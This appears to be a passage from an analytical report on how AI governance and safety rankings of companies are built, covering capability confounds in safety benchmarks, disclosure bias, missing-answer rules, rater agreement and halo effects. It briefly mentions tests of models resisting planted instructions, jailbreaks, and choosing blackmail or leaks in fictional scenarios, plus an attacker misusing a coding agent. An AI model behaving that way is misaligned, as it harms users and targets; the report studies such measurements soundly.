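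Wan and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, the choices of the people in charge, because companies facing the same industry-wide pressures behave so differently. Between 2024 and 2025, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Some of the change reflects new and stricter indicators, but those applied to everyone, and IBM and Writer improved under them. Meta made one visible choice to disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

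Leadership choice also fits xAI better than the other explanations do. The company's rivals face similar lawsuits and sell to similar customers, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. In 2026 xAI also failed for the first time to submit the institute's survey, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. But nobody has compared what the leaders of these companies decided, or why, so the case for this explanation rests mostly on the failure of the measured causes to account for the differences.

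### Why they partly agree

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top three places for governance and were all in the top four on Arena in March. Two explanations for this overlap are common, and both have some support.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities, paying outside testers and writing detailed policies all take money and staff, which companies with successful models can afford. Wan and colleagues think this is why the Forum's members do slightly better than other companies on disclosures about how their models are used, since many of those disclosures are written policies. But wealth alone is a poor predictor of scores. In the transparency index, the six established technology companies averaged 41 points and the seven start-ups 40. A tight budget might explain Mistral's low scores but can't explain xAI's or Meta's.

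The other explanation is that powerful models attract scrutiny and legal duties. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The earlier suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 was a similar case. Companies with mediocre models do not get such requests. New laws in California, New York and Illinois also affect many companies in the safety index. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

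This better explains why capable companies have documents than why some of those documents are good. xAI updated its framework under the same pressure as the others, but the reviewers found its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to release decisions. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment, but that shared environment doesn't explain why DeepSeek failed and the other two narrowly passed.

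### The argument that stronger models need stronger controls

Some people would object to separating the two rankings at all, arguing that how well a company is governed can be judged only in relation to what its models can do. For example, a model needs a very good filter for questions about weapons if it can help someone build a weapon, but no filter if it can't.

Bengio and colleagues describe how the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie extra safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level, though its tests had not confirmed this. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning about chemical and biological risks. More recently, OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users,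 as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports.

The example of the imaginary Providers A and B supports the objection, since A has better safeguards but still poses more risk. If society accepted a risk of 20 from any one company, A would need safeguards that are 75% effective because its inherent risk is 80, while B, with an inherent risk of 30, would need safeguards that are only 33% effective.

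This is a good argument for reading a governance score next to a measure of dangerous capability, but not for adding the two together. Capability determines how much control a company needs but doesn't show how much it has, so adding the scores rewards a company for being more capable even though that means it needs more control. Averaging the two ranks in the table of six companies would put xAI, at 3.5, ahead of Alibaba, at 4.5. Yet xAI had the more capable model and the lower governance score, and by the objectors' own reasoning both should count against it. Arena scores are also a poor measure of the need for controls, since users vote for the answer they prefer and rarely ask for help with a cyberattack.

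Controls do not reliably grow with capability in practice either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A rival's progress can then give a company a reason to continue with a model that its earlier policy would have stopped.

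## Choosing the providers and indicators for a governance ranking

Anyone building a governance ranking first has to decide which companies to include and what to count. Four published designs make these choices differently. The Future of Life Institute grades a broad range of safety practices. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, scores only safety frameworks. Wan and colleagues count what companies disclose. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), tracks what companies do to prevent an existential catastrophe from future AI.

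| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's rating | Transparency index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Stein-Perlman |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Indicators | 37 in 6 domains | 65 in 4 dimensions | 100 in 3 domains | Weighted criteria in categories such as planning |
| Evidence | Public material, test results, company survey | Safety frameworks only | Companies' own reports or public documents | Public information |
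| Companies included | Makers of leading models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia | Companies that published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit | Prominent developers, including some that submitted no report | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek |
| Edition | July 2026 | 2025 frameworks | 2025 | May 2025, unmaintained since September 2025 |

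### What each scope buys and costs

The Future of Life Institute's ranking has a broad scope, so its graders can mark down a company that writes good policies but ignores them. However, this also means that a company's overall grade combines very different things. Anthropic's C+, for example, is an average that includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparing for extreme risks.

The institute also used only indicators for which it could find evidence that separates the companies, so it left out spending on protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), which companies rarely disclose. AI Lab Watch does cover preparations to protect weights, and Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 5% in that category. An indicator on which everyone scores near zero hardly affects the order. Someone who publishes only ranks can drop it, but someone who publishes grades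 should keep it, because without it every company looks better than it is. Such low scores still need careful reading, since Stein-Perlman admits in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling "great about the numbers" and describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

SaferAI's narrow scope buys detail. For each of 780 pairs of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, had covered all public documents. The team then dropped model cards (the technical reports that companies publish with a model) and research papers for three reasons:

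- A framework is a formal commitment to continuing risk management, while a model card or paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find weaknesses that nobody has listed yet. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether it continued.
- Companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones.
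- Model cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

These are good reasons for rating promises this way, but they are less convincing for rating governance as a whole. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Broader ratings also give credit for safety research and model cards. A reader who used SaferAI's ranking to judge how much safety work each company does would probably have put these two in the wrong order.

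Counting disclosures makes scoring simpler, but it rewards a company for disclosing something, whatever it discloses. Wan and colleagues even give credit to a company that says it doesn't know a figure, such as its energy use, and names the supplier that does. Their choice of subjects also affects the scores. Most of IBM's 49-point lead over Anthropic comes from the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs. On the other 66, the lead is only 15 to 18 points. The 34 include water use in training, which someone worried about dangerous models has little reason to care about.

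The designs also differ in how much they change between editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for 2025 and kept only nine unchanged, partly because the old ones had become too easy. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as "text generation". The revision made the index more useful for 2025 but harder to compare with earlier years. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 of its earlier indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use.

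### Commitments, practices and outcomes

An indicator can record what a company says it will do, what it does, or what happens as a result. SaferAI's risk tolerance criterion measures commitment, because a company meets it by stating in its framework the most risk it will accept. The Future of Life Institute's indicator on human uplift trials measures practice, because the company has to run controlled experiments on how much its model helps people cause harm. The institute's record of serious safety incidents measures outcomes.

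Commitments are easy to find and compare, and some are legally enforceable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But companies can break commitments with little consequence. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Practices are better evidence of how a company is run, but outsiders often cannot see them. Outcomes matter most to the public, but they also depend on luck, on how many people use a model and on how capable it is.

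The wording of an indicator can decide which companies get credit. xAI pays outsiders for reporting ordinary security flaws, but its programme excludes model behaviour and AI safety problems. A rater who asked only whether a company has a "bug bounty" would give xAI full credit. The Future of Life Institute looks mainly for programmes that cover jailbreaks and similar flaws. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but its programme is private. Wan and colleagues require a public one, which may be why they gave the 2025 point for bug bounties to OpenAI but not to Anthropic.

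### Which companies appear

Together, the four designs cover 20 companies. Only five (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) appear in all four, and ten appear in just one.

The Future of Life Institute concentrates on companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest heavily. When the institute used Arena's ranking to help choose nine companies, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. Without such an exception, a company with weak models is left out, however well or badly it manages risk, and a company can drop out because its rivals' models improved. Selecting by capability makes sense in a study of severe public danger, to which weak models contribute less, but it is less helpful to a business choosing a supplier, which will find no grade for Amazon, Microsoft, IBM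 or Cohere.

SaferAI rates only companies that have published a framework, so a company can avoid a bad score by publishing nothing. Cohere came last with 8% for a thin framework. Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and four others had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks but had not done so, as Stelling and colleagues mention in a footnote. These six companies were therefore left out of the ranking. If each had received a zero, the median score would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%, and Cohere would have been twelfth of eighteen. The Future of Life Institute does grade companies without a framework, and it gave Mistral an F in the domain that covers frameworks.

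Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. They also scored six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, and Mistral to represent Europe. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score, so refusing kept some companies out of the ranking but not others. The seven that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the six scored without reports averaged 25. If the ten unscored companies had also averaged 25, the average for all 23 would have been 34 instead of the published 41.

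A fairer approach is to fix the list of companies before looking at their models or documents. A buyer could use its shortlist of suppliers, and a regulator could use every company above a certain number of users. A company that has not published an expected document should get a zero for it and stay in the ranking.

### How capability gets into a governance score

Choosing companies by model strength affects which ones appear in a ranking. Model strength can also affect their scores, mainly through safety benchmarks. If a model can do better on these benchmarks just by knowing more or reasoning better, its developer gets governance credit for capability.

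Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to detect this problem. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted more because of its units. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores, z₁ to z₁₂, that best separates the models:

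capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, the researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

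On about half of the safety benchmarks, scores mostly tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. On some other tests, more capable models scored worse. They were more likely to repeat the answer a user wanted to hear (−0.67) and somewhat easier to jailbreak with human-written prompts (−0.31). The correlation was −0.88 on a test that lowers a model's score for knowledge useful in biological weapons. A strong negative correlation also distorts a governance score, by penalising the developers of capable models.

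Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They recommend that every new safety benchmark be reported with its correlation with capability, and that developers keep checking this correlation for older benchmarks as models change.

Four of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain are safety benchmarks or collections of them. Eight of the nine companies have results (Meta's newest model has none), so their ranking on each test can be compared with their Arena ranking in March 2026.

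| Benchmark | What it tests | Best | Worst | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Refusing harmful requests, avoiding social bias | Alibaba | Mistral | 0.49 |
| AIR-Bench | Refusing requests that break laws or company policies | Z.ai | Mistral | 0.17 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, fairness, privacy and similar qualities | Anthropic | Mistral | 0.45 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Honesty under pressure, resistance to misuse, calibration | Anthropic | Mistral | 0.81 |

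The dashboard has the highest correlation, although the institute included it partly because its tests were supposed to have little connection with general capability. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. One of the dashboard's six tests shows how capability can affect the results. It measures miscalibration, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on a very hard exam. Suppose two models both state 90% confidence in every answer, but one gets 20% right and the other 45%. Their gaps are 70 and 45 points. The second model scores much better because it gets more answers right, even though its stated confidence is the same.

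The eight companies rank in the same order without the calibration test, so calibration is not the whole explanation. The companies with the strongest models may simply do more safety work, and the correlation cannot rule that out.

The effect on the institute's overall scores was probably small. Its graders choose their own weights, but if they had weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks would have made up about 7% of the total (4/9 of one domain out of six). Going from the worst grade to the best on all four would then add 0.32 points, which is more than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) but far less than Anthropic's lead over xAI (2.01). The graders also seem to have considered much more than the benchmarks. xAI matched Google DeepMind on three of the four averages and beat it on the other, yet it got an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C.

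### One label, several safety orders

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit, tested whether a buyer could use one safety benchmark in place of another. It compared developers and also ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and has it label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its unsafe labels that are correct. F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but specificity, the share of harmless records the model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only +0.16. The same answers can therefore look like a measure of knowledge or like something nearly independent of it, depending on which score a rater picks.

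F1 can also reward a program that labels every record unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program catches all of them and is right in 52.7% of its alarms. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Specificity instead gives a perfect score to a program that labels every record safe.

Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, and each put a different model first:

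| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent (resisting planted instructions) | AgentHarm (not completing harmful tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1st | Tied 6th | 4th |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and it may rank first on AgentHarm partly because it is less capable. The scoring counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. *HEARSAYBENCH* suggests a similar problem with advice. Its four weakest models scored higher on avoiding harm than on giving usable advice, perhaps because thin, generic answers recommend little that could go wrong. Even so, those four were still the least safe of the 15 models.

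The three benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can all be valid even though they disagree. But a rater who picks one and calls it "safety" is also picking the winner. Small samples add to the problem. With the first seven models, the audit found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with all 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The correlations in the previous table cover only eight companies, so they need the same caution.

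### Adjusting for capability

A rater who wants to keep a safety benchmark can adjust for capability by comparing each model's score with the score its capability would predict. In the audit, the researchers ranked the models on a safety test, on an outside measure such as resistance to jailbreaks, and on capability. They fitted a straight line to predict each of the first two ranks from the capability rank, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of differences between actual and predicted ranks. This partial rank correlation shows whether the two measures still agree once capability is accounted for.

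The same idea can adjust a company's place on a single test. For the eight companies on the Center for AI Safety dashboard, the line is

expected safety rank = 4.5 + 0.81 × (Arena rank − 4.5)

OpenAI was fourth of the eight on Arena, which gave it an expected safety rank of 4.1. Its actual safety rank was 2, about two places better than expected. Google was third on Arena, with an expected safety rank of 3.3, but came sixth, nearly three places worse. Anthropic was first on both Arena and safety. Because its expected safety rank was 1.7, it did only 0.7 places better than expected, and after adjustment it falls from first to fourth, behind OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba.

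Anthropic's fall shows why adjusted scores need careful interpretation. A company that leads on capability is already expected to rank near the top, so it has little room to exceed its expected rank. Using the tests' actual scores instead of ranks would reduce this problem. But if Anthropic's success pays for both better models and more safety research, the adjustment still removes some of the credit for the research, because a correlation cannot separate it from the effect of capability.

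The result also depends on how the rater measures capability. The audit used MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither tests planning or tool use, so skill at those could still affect the "adjusted" score. After the adjustment, the clearest remaining correlation was between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance (+0.72, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both test whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their agreement is some evidence that each measures this well, but not that either measures safety in general.

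Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test scored by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. The correlation can also change as new models appear. In the audit, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40, although the samples were too small to show that the difference was real.

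### A test for each proposed indicator

Adjusting a governance score for capability afterwards leaves so much unsettled that it is better to keep capability out from the start. A rater can do this by checking whether each proposed indicator would change if the model became more capable and the company did nothing else.

| Proposed indicator | Effect of greater capability alone | What to do with it |
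|---|---|---|
| The company publishes its whistleblowing policy | None | Keep |
| Outside experts test models before release | None | Keep |
| The model does well on a test of ethical knowledge | Score rises | Leave out |
| The model lacks knowledge useful for weapons | Score falls | Use as a measure of danger |
| Few serious incidents involve the company's models | Score probably falls | Score the company's response |

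Incidents are the hardest indicators to classify. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. A weaker agent would have been less useful to the attackers, so a rater who simply counts incidents penalises Anthropic partly for building a good one. But leaving incidents out would ignore some of the best evidence of whether safeguards work. A rater can instead score what the company controlled, such as how quickly it noticed, whether it told the victims and how much it published. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and released a report, which critics said lacked technical detail.

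Some indicators should fail the test. For example, a score for whether a company's safeguards are strong enough for its current model measures residual risk, so a rater who includes such a score should report it separately from scores for the quality of the company's practices.

When it isn't obvious how much an indicator depends on the model, a rater can compare the scores of a small and a large model that one company released under the same policies. A big difference suggests that the indicator depends heavily on the model. The comparison works best across several companies, because a developer sometimes gives its strongest model extra safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

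## Gathering evidence and scoring it

Raters usually see what companies publish rather than what they do, and the resulting error is called disclosure bias. Raters also make judgements when they score the evidence, and some rankings show readers much more of that judgement than others do.

### Companies that write their own reports

In the 2025 transparency index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored on average about 29 points higher than the six for which Wan and colleagues collected the evidence. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the first group as IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, and the second as Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

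Writing its own report almost certainly raises a company's score, because the company can reveal things outsiders could never find, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point. The share was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its use.

But the companies chose whether to take part, and those with more to show had more reason to, so the 29-point gap does not measure the effect of writing a report. Wan and colleagues checked for this self-selection with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable model weights or terms of use. Writing a report should make no difference to these, yet the companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5. If the same gap held across all 100 indicators,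 it would account for 18 of the 29 points. Six indicators are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the two groups differed in openness before anyone wrote a report.

The average for the first group also depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four companies in the group averaged 36.5 points, and Anthropic, which did not write a report, scored higher than each of them with 46. In a better test, the researchers would search for evidence on every company themselves, record a score, and then score the company again after adding the evidence it supplies. The difference between the two scores would show how much each company gained by taking part.

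### What replies add

Wan and colleagues did something similar at a later stage. They sent all 13 companies their initial scores and gave them a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points, from about 31. Roughly a quarter of the points in the final index therefore came from this stage, although a few of the changes came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, more than Mistral's entire score.

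Wan and colleagues name two of the six companies that wrote no report, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as having engaged with their scores. Those two averaged 39 points, and the other four averaged 18. Here too, the companies that engaged may have been more open to begin with.

In a transparency index, points gained this way are legitimate, because the answers become public and make the company more transparent. They can mislead in a ranking of how well companies manage risk, because describing a security practice doesn't improve it. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration certain security practices had published nothing about protecting their model weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for describing such protections, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures.

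Outsiders also miss information that is already public. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found material that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers checked the agent's findings by hand, because some were irrelevant, and then combined the two sets. A ranking based on one person's search would probably have overlooked something on about one indicator in eight.

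### Surveys and missing answers

The Future of Life Institute supplements public evidence with a survey. In April 2026 it sent nine companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The five companies that replied took the top five places in the index. If replying had nothing to do with rank, this would happen once in 126 times. As with the transparency reports, companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them. Replies also give the graders more evidence, and replying is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. With equal weights, that indicator could add at most 0.07 to a company's overall score. This hardly matters for most companies, but Z.ai, which replied, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did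 not.

The survey is still useful because it can supply information that companies haven't published. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so for Google DeepMind and Meta the graders had to rely on details from the survey or on related public material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The institute publishes the replies in full, but says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

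Every ranking needs a rule for the questions that remain unanswered. Suppose a company meets four of ten indicators, fails two and reveals nothing about the other four:

| Rule for missing answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Leave them blank | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Give a range | 4 of 10 to 8 of 10 | 40–80% |

Excluding missing answers from the score rewards companies for withholding information. If this company also hid its two failures, its score would rise to 4 out of 4, or 100%. Counting missing answers as failures removes that incentive, but it treats a company that does something without disclosing it the same as one that doesn't do it at all.

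The better way to score a company's silence depends on the indicator. If the indicator is whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, silence is a failure, but if it is whether managers retaliate against whistleblowers, silence leaves the answer unknown, and a range of scores is more accurate than a single one. Ranges make the ranking messier, because companies whose ranges overlap have no definite order, but they accurately reflect what the rater knows.

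Stelling and colleagues give 0% when a safety framework doesn't mention a criterion, which is reasonable because they rate only what frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute lets its graders decide how to treat missing information, and they disagreed. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A lack of reports could mean that employees are safe, that they are afraid to speak, or that no journalist has looked.

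### Language and jurisdiction

Raters find more evidence in languages they read and in legal systems they know. In the transparency index, American companies averaged 43 points and non-American companies 35.5. Most of the difference came from indicators about how people use a model and how the company oversees that use. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that English-language Google searches may have missed some of this information. To reduce the problem, a Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra round of research on Alibaba and DeepSeek.

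Translation cannot remove the bias from an indicator based on American institutions. Companies earn one point in the index for coordinating with government bodies after a model's release. The researchers, who all work in the United States, note that Chinese companies may do this through channels that the indicator doesn't cover.

The Future of Life Institute briefs its graders on Chinese regulation in each domain, covering national laws, local rules, technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. The institute reasons that American and European practice relies more on voluntary policies and public documents, so a grader who expects these may misjudge a company that mainly follows regulations.

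The briefing is a sensible addition, but laws show only what a company must do, and graders still need evidence of what it does. The institute has not published a comparison of grades with and without the briefing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the briefing changed the grades. The institute could measure the effect by giving the briefing to half the graders at the start and to the rest after they had submitted provisional grades.

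### One sentence, three scoring methods

Wan and colleagues answer each indicator with yes or no. Stelling and colleagues use a scale with seven levels, each with a written description:

| Score | How well the framework covers the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly covered, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately covered, with important gaps |
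| 75% | Well covered, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts for letter grades, one per company for each domain.

Suppose a company's policy says, "Before releasing a major new model, we may invite outside experts to test it for dangerous capabilities, where appropriate."

On a yes-or-no scale, the score depends on how strict the question is. A sentence that mentions outside testing but names no testers earns a point for "Does the company mention outside testing?" but not for "Does the company name the outsiders who tested its current model?" Wan and colleagues ask the stricter kind of question, so they would give the sentence no points.

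On SaferAI's scale, the sentence would probably get 10% or 25%, because it mentions the practice but gives almost no detail, and Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary phrases such as "we may". A firmer version could earn 75%, for example: "Before every release, two independent organisations will test the model for four weeks, and we will publish their findings." Both versions would get a point on the lenient yes-or-no question and nothing on the strict one, since neither names a tester.

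A grader for the Future of Life Institute would read the sentence with the rest of the company's evidence and give one grade for the whole domain, without fixed weights for the indicators. The sentence should count for little in the Risk Assessment domain, because the institute looks there for tests that companies have carried out, not for promises. It could count for more under Safety Frameworks, where one grader might care most about outside testing and give the company a D (1.0), while another might be impressed by other parts of the framework and give it a C+ (2.3). The published result would reflect the average, 1.65, and a reader could not tell that the two had disagreed.

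Yes-or-no scoring works well for facts anyone can check, such as whether a document is public. A scale with written levels is better for judging how firm and detailed a commitment is. A panel can weigh things that are hard to reduce to a checklist, such as whether a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI is credible. But this freedom to judge makes the panel's grades the hardest to reproduce, especially since the individual grades are confidential.

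Small differences in judgement can change the order under all three methods. In SaferAI's rating, moving one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% raises a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and two would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. In the transparency index, three more points would put Amazon ahead of Google. In the safety index, one expert who graded a company one full letter grade higher in one domain could raise its overall score by about 0.02, even if all seven experts graded that domain. That would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

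Letter grades also hide how close a score is to the next grade. In the institute's table, a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it appears as a C in the table, although it is listed as a C+ in the accompanying text. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost a B− but appears as a C+ in the table. The numerical scores are therefore better for comparing companies.

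### Agreement between scorers

When two people score the same evidence separately, their rate of agreement shows how much the scores depend on who does the scoring. Two members of the transparency index team independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was about 85% in the two earlier editions.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Most companies fail most indicators, so two people who answered "no" most of the time would often match without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

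kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The calculation needs the share of points that each scorer awarded, which Wan and colleagues do not report. The average final score was 40.69, and replies had added 9.71, so a reasonable assumption is that each scorer awarded about 31% of the points. Two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would both say yes in 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%, of cases and both say no in 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%. Chance agreement is therefore about 57%, and

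kappa = (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.75

The scorers' agreement was thus about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The assumption that both awarded the same share hardly affects this result. With 138 disagreements, their shares could differ by at most 10.6 percentage points, and even then kappa would be about 0.75.

A more important assumption is that the same rate applies to every company. Anyone who knows the industry would expect IBM to earn many more points than xAI, and that knowledge alone produces some agreement. Calculating chance agreement separately for each company from its final score raises it to about 62% and lowers kappa to about 0.72. Either kappa is good for a task that requires this much interpretation.

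Even so, 138 disagreements average more than ten per company, and each was worth a full point. Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored within six points of one another, so their order may depend on how the researchers resolved a few of these disagreements.

Stelling and colleagues report no measure of agreement between scorers. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the governance dimension, and two more then reviewed all the scores. Review catches careless errors and inconsistencies, but it doesn't replace independent scoring, because a reviewer who has seen a score of 25% may be reluctant to change it to 50%. Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing quotations, so anyone else can score the same passages and measure the agreement.

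The Future of Life Institute doesn't report how much its panelists agree either, and outsiders can't calculate this from the average grades. Three Bs have the same average as an A, a B and a C, but the panelists agree much less in the second case. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without revealing who gave them.

A simple match rate or basic kappa would be too harsh for either ranking, because both would treat 25% against 50% as being as serious a disagreement as 0% against 100%. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two grades are close. The intraclass correlation suits a panel whose members all grade the same companies, because it compares the differences between companies with the differences between graders.

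### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a company tends to influence every separate score. A rater who admires a company's safety research may also read its vague whistleblowing policy generously. This can make a ranking look better supported than it is, because six good grades that come from one impression are not six separate pieces of evidence.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, tested for a halo effect in a bank's comparison of ten platforms for building AI agents. After live demonstrations, a panel of the bank's staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including memory, planning, ease of use and support for common technical standards. The researchers then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of scores rise and fall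 together. With k separate scores for each platform,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the separate scores' variances / variance of the total)

If two scores each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, their total has a variance of 2, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/2) = 0. If they always move together, the total has a variance of 4, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. A high alpha is desirable in a questionnaire whose items should all measure the same thing, but suspicious when the scores should measure different things.

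The bank's nine scores had an alpha of 0.98, and eight of them had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues see no good reason why a platform's memory and its support for technical standards should be so closely correlated, and they conclude that the panel mostly scored its overall impression of each demonstration. The ninth score, ease of use, had a correlation of 0.66, so the panel could separate at least one quality from the rest.

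Alternatively, some products may really be better at nearly everything. Comparing individual raters' scores can help distinguish the two explanations. For example, if one rater's memory scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the same rater's planning scores, but only 0.6 with another rater's planning scores, the lower figure reflects whatever both raters saw in the products, and the extra 0.3 suggests a halo effect in the first rater's scores. The bank had kept only averages, so Ali and colleagues could not make this comparison. The comparison would also miss a halo effect shared by the whole panel, such as one caused by a polished demonstration, because it would raise both correlations.

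Alpha can also be calculated for the published governance rankings. With letter grades converted to numbers, it is 0.97 across the Future of Life Institute's six domains, nearly as high as the bank's. It is 0.83 across SaferAI's four dimensions. Because alpha tends to rise with the number of scores, the average correlation between pairs is a fairer comparison. That average is 0.85 for the institute's domains and 0.60 for SaferAI's dimensions.

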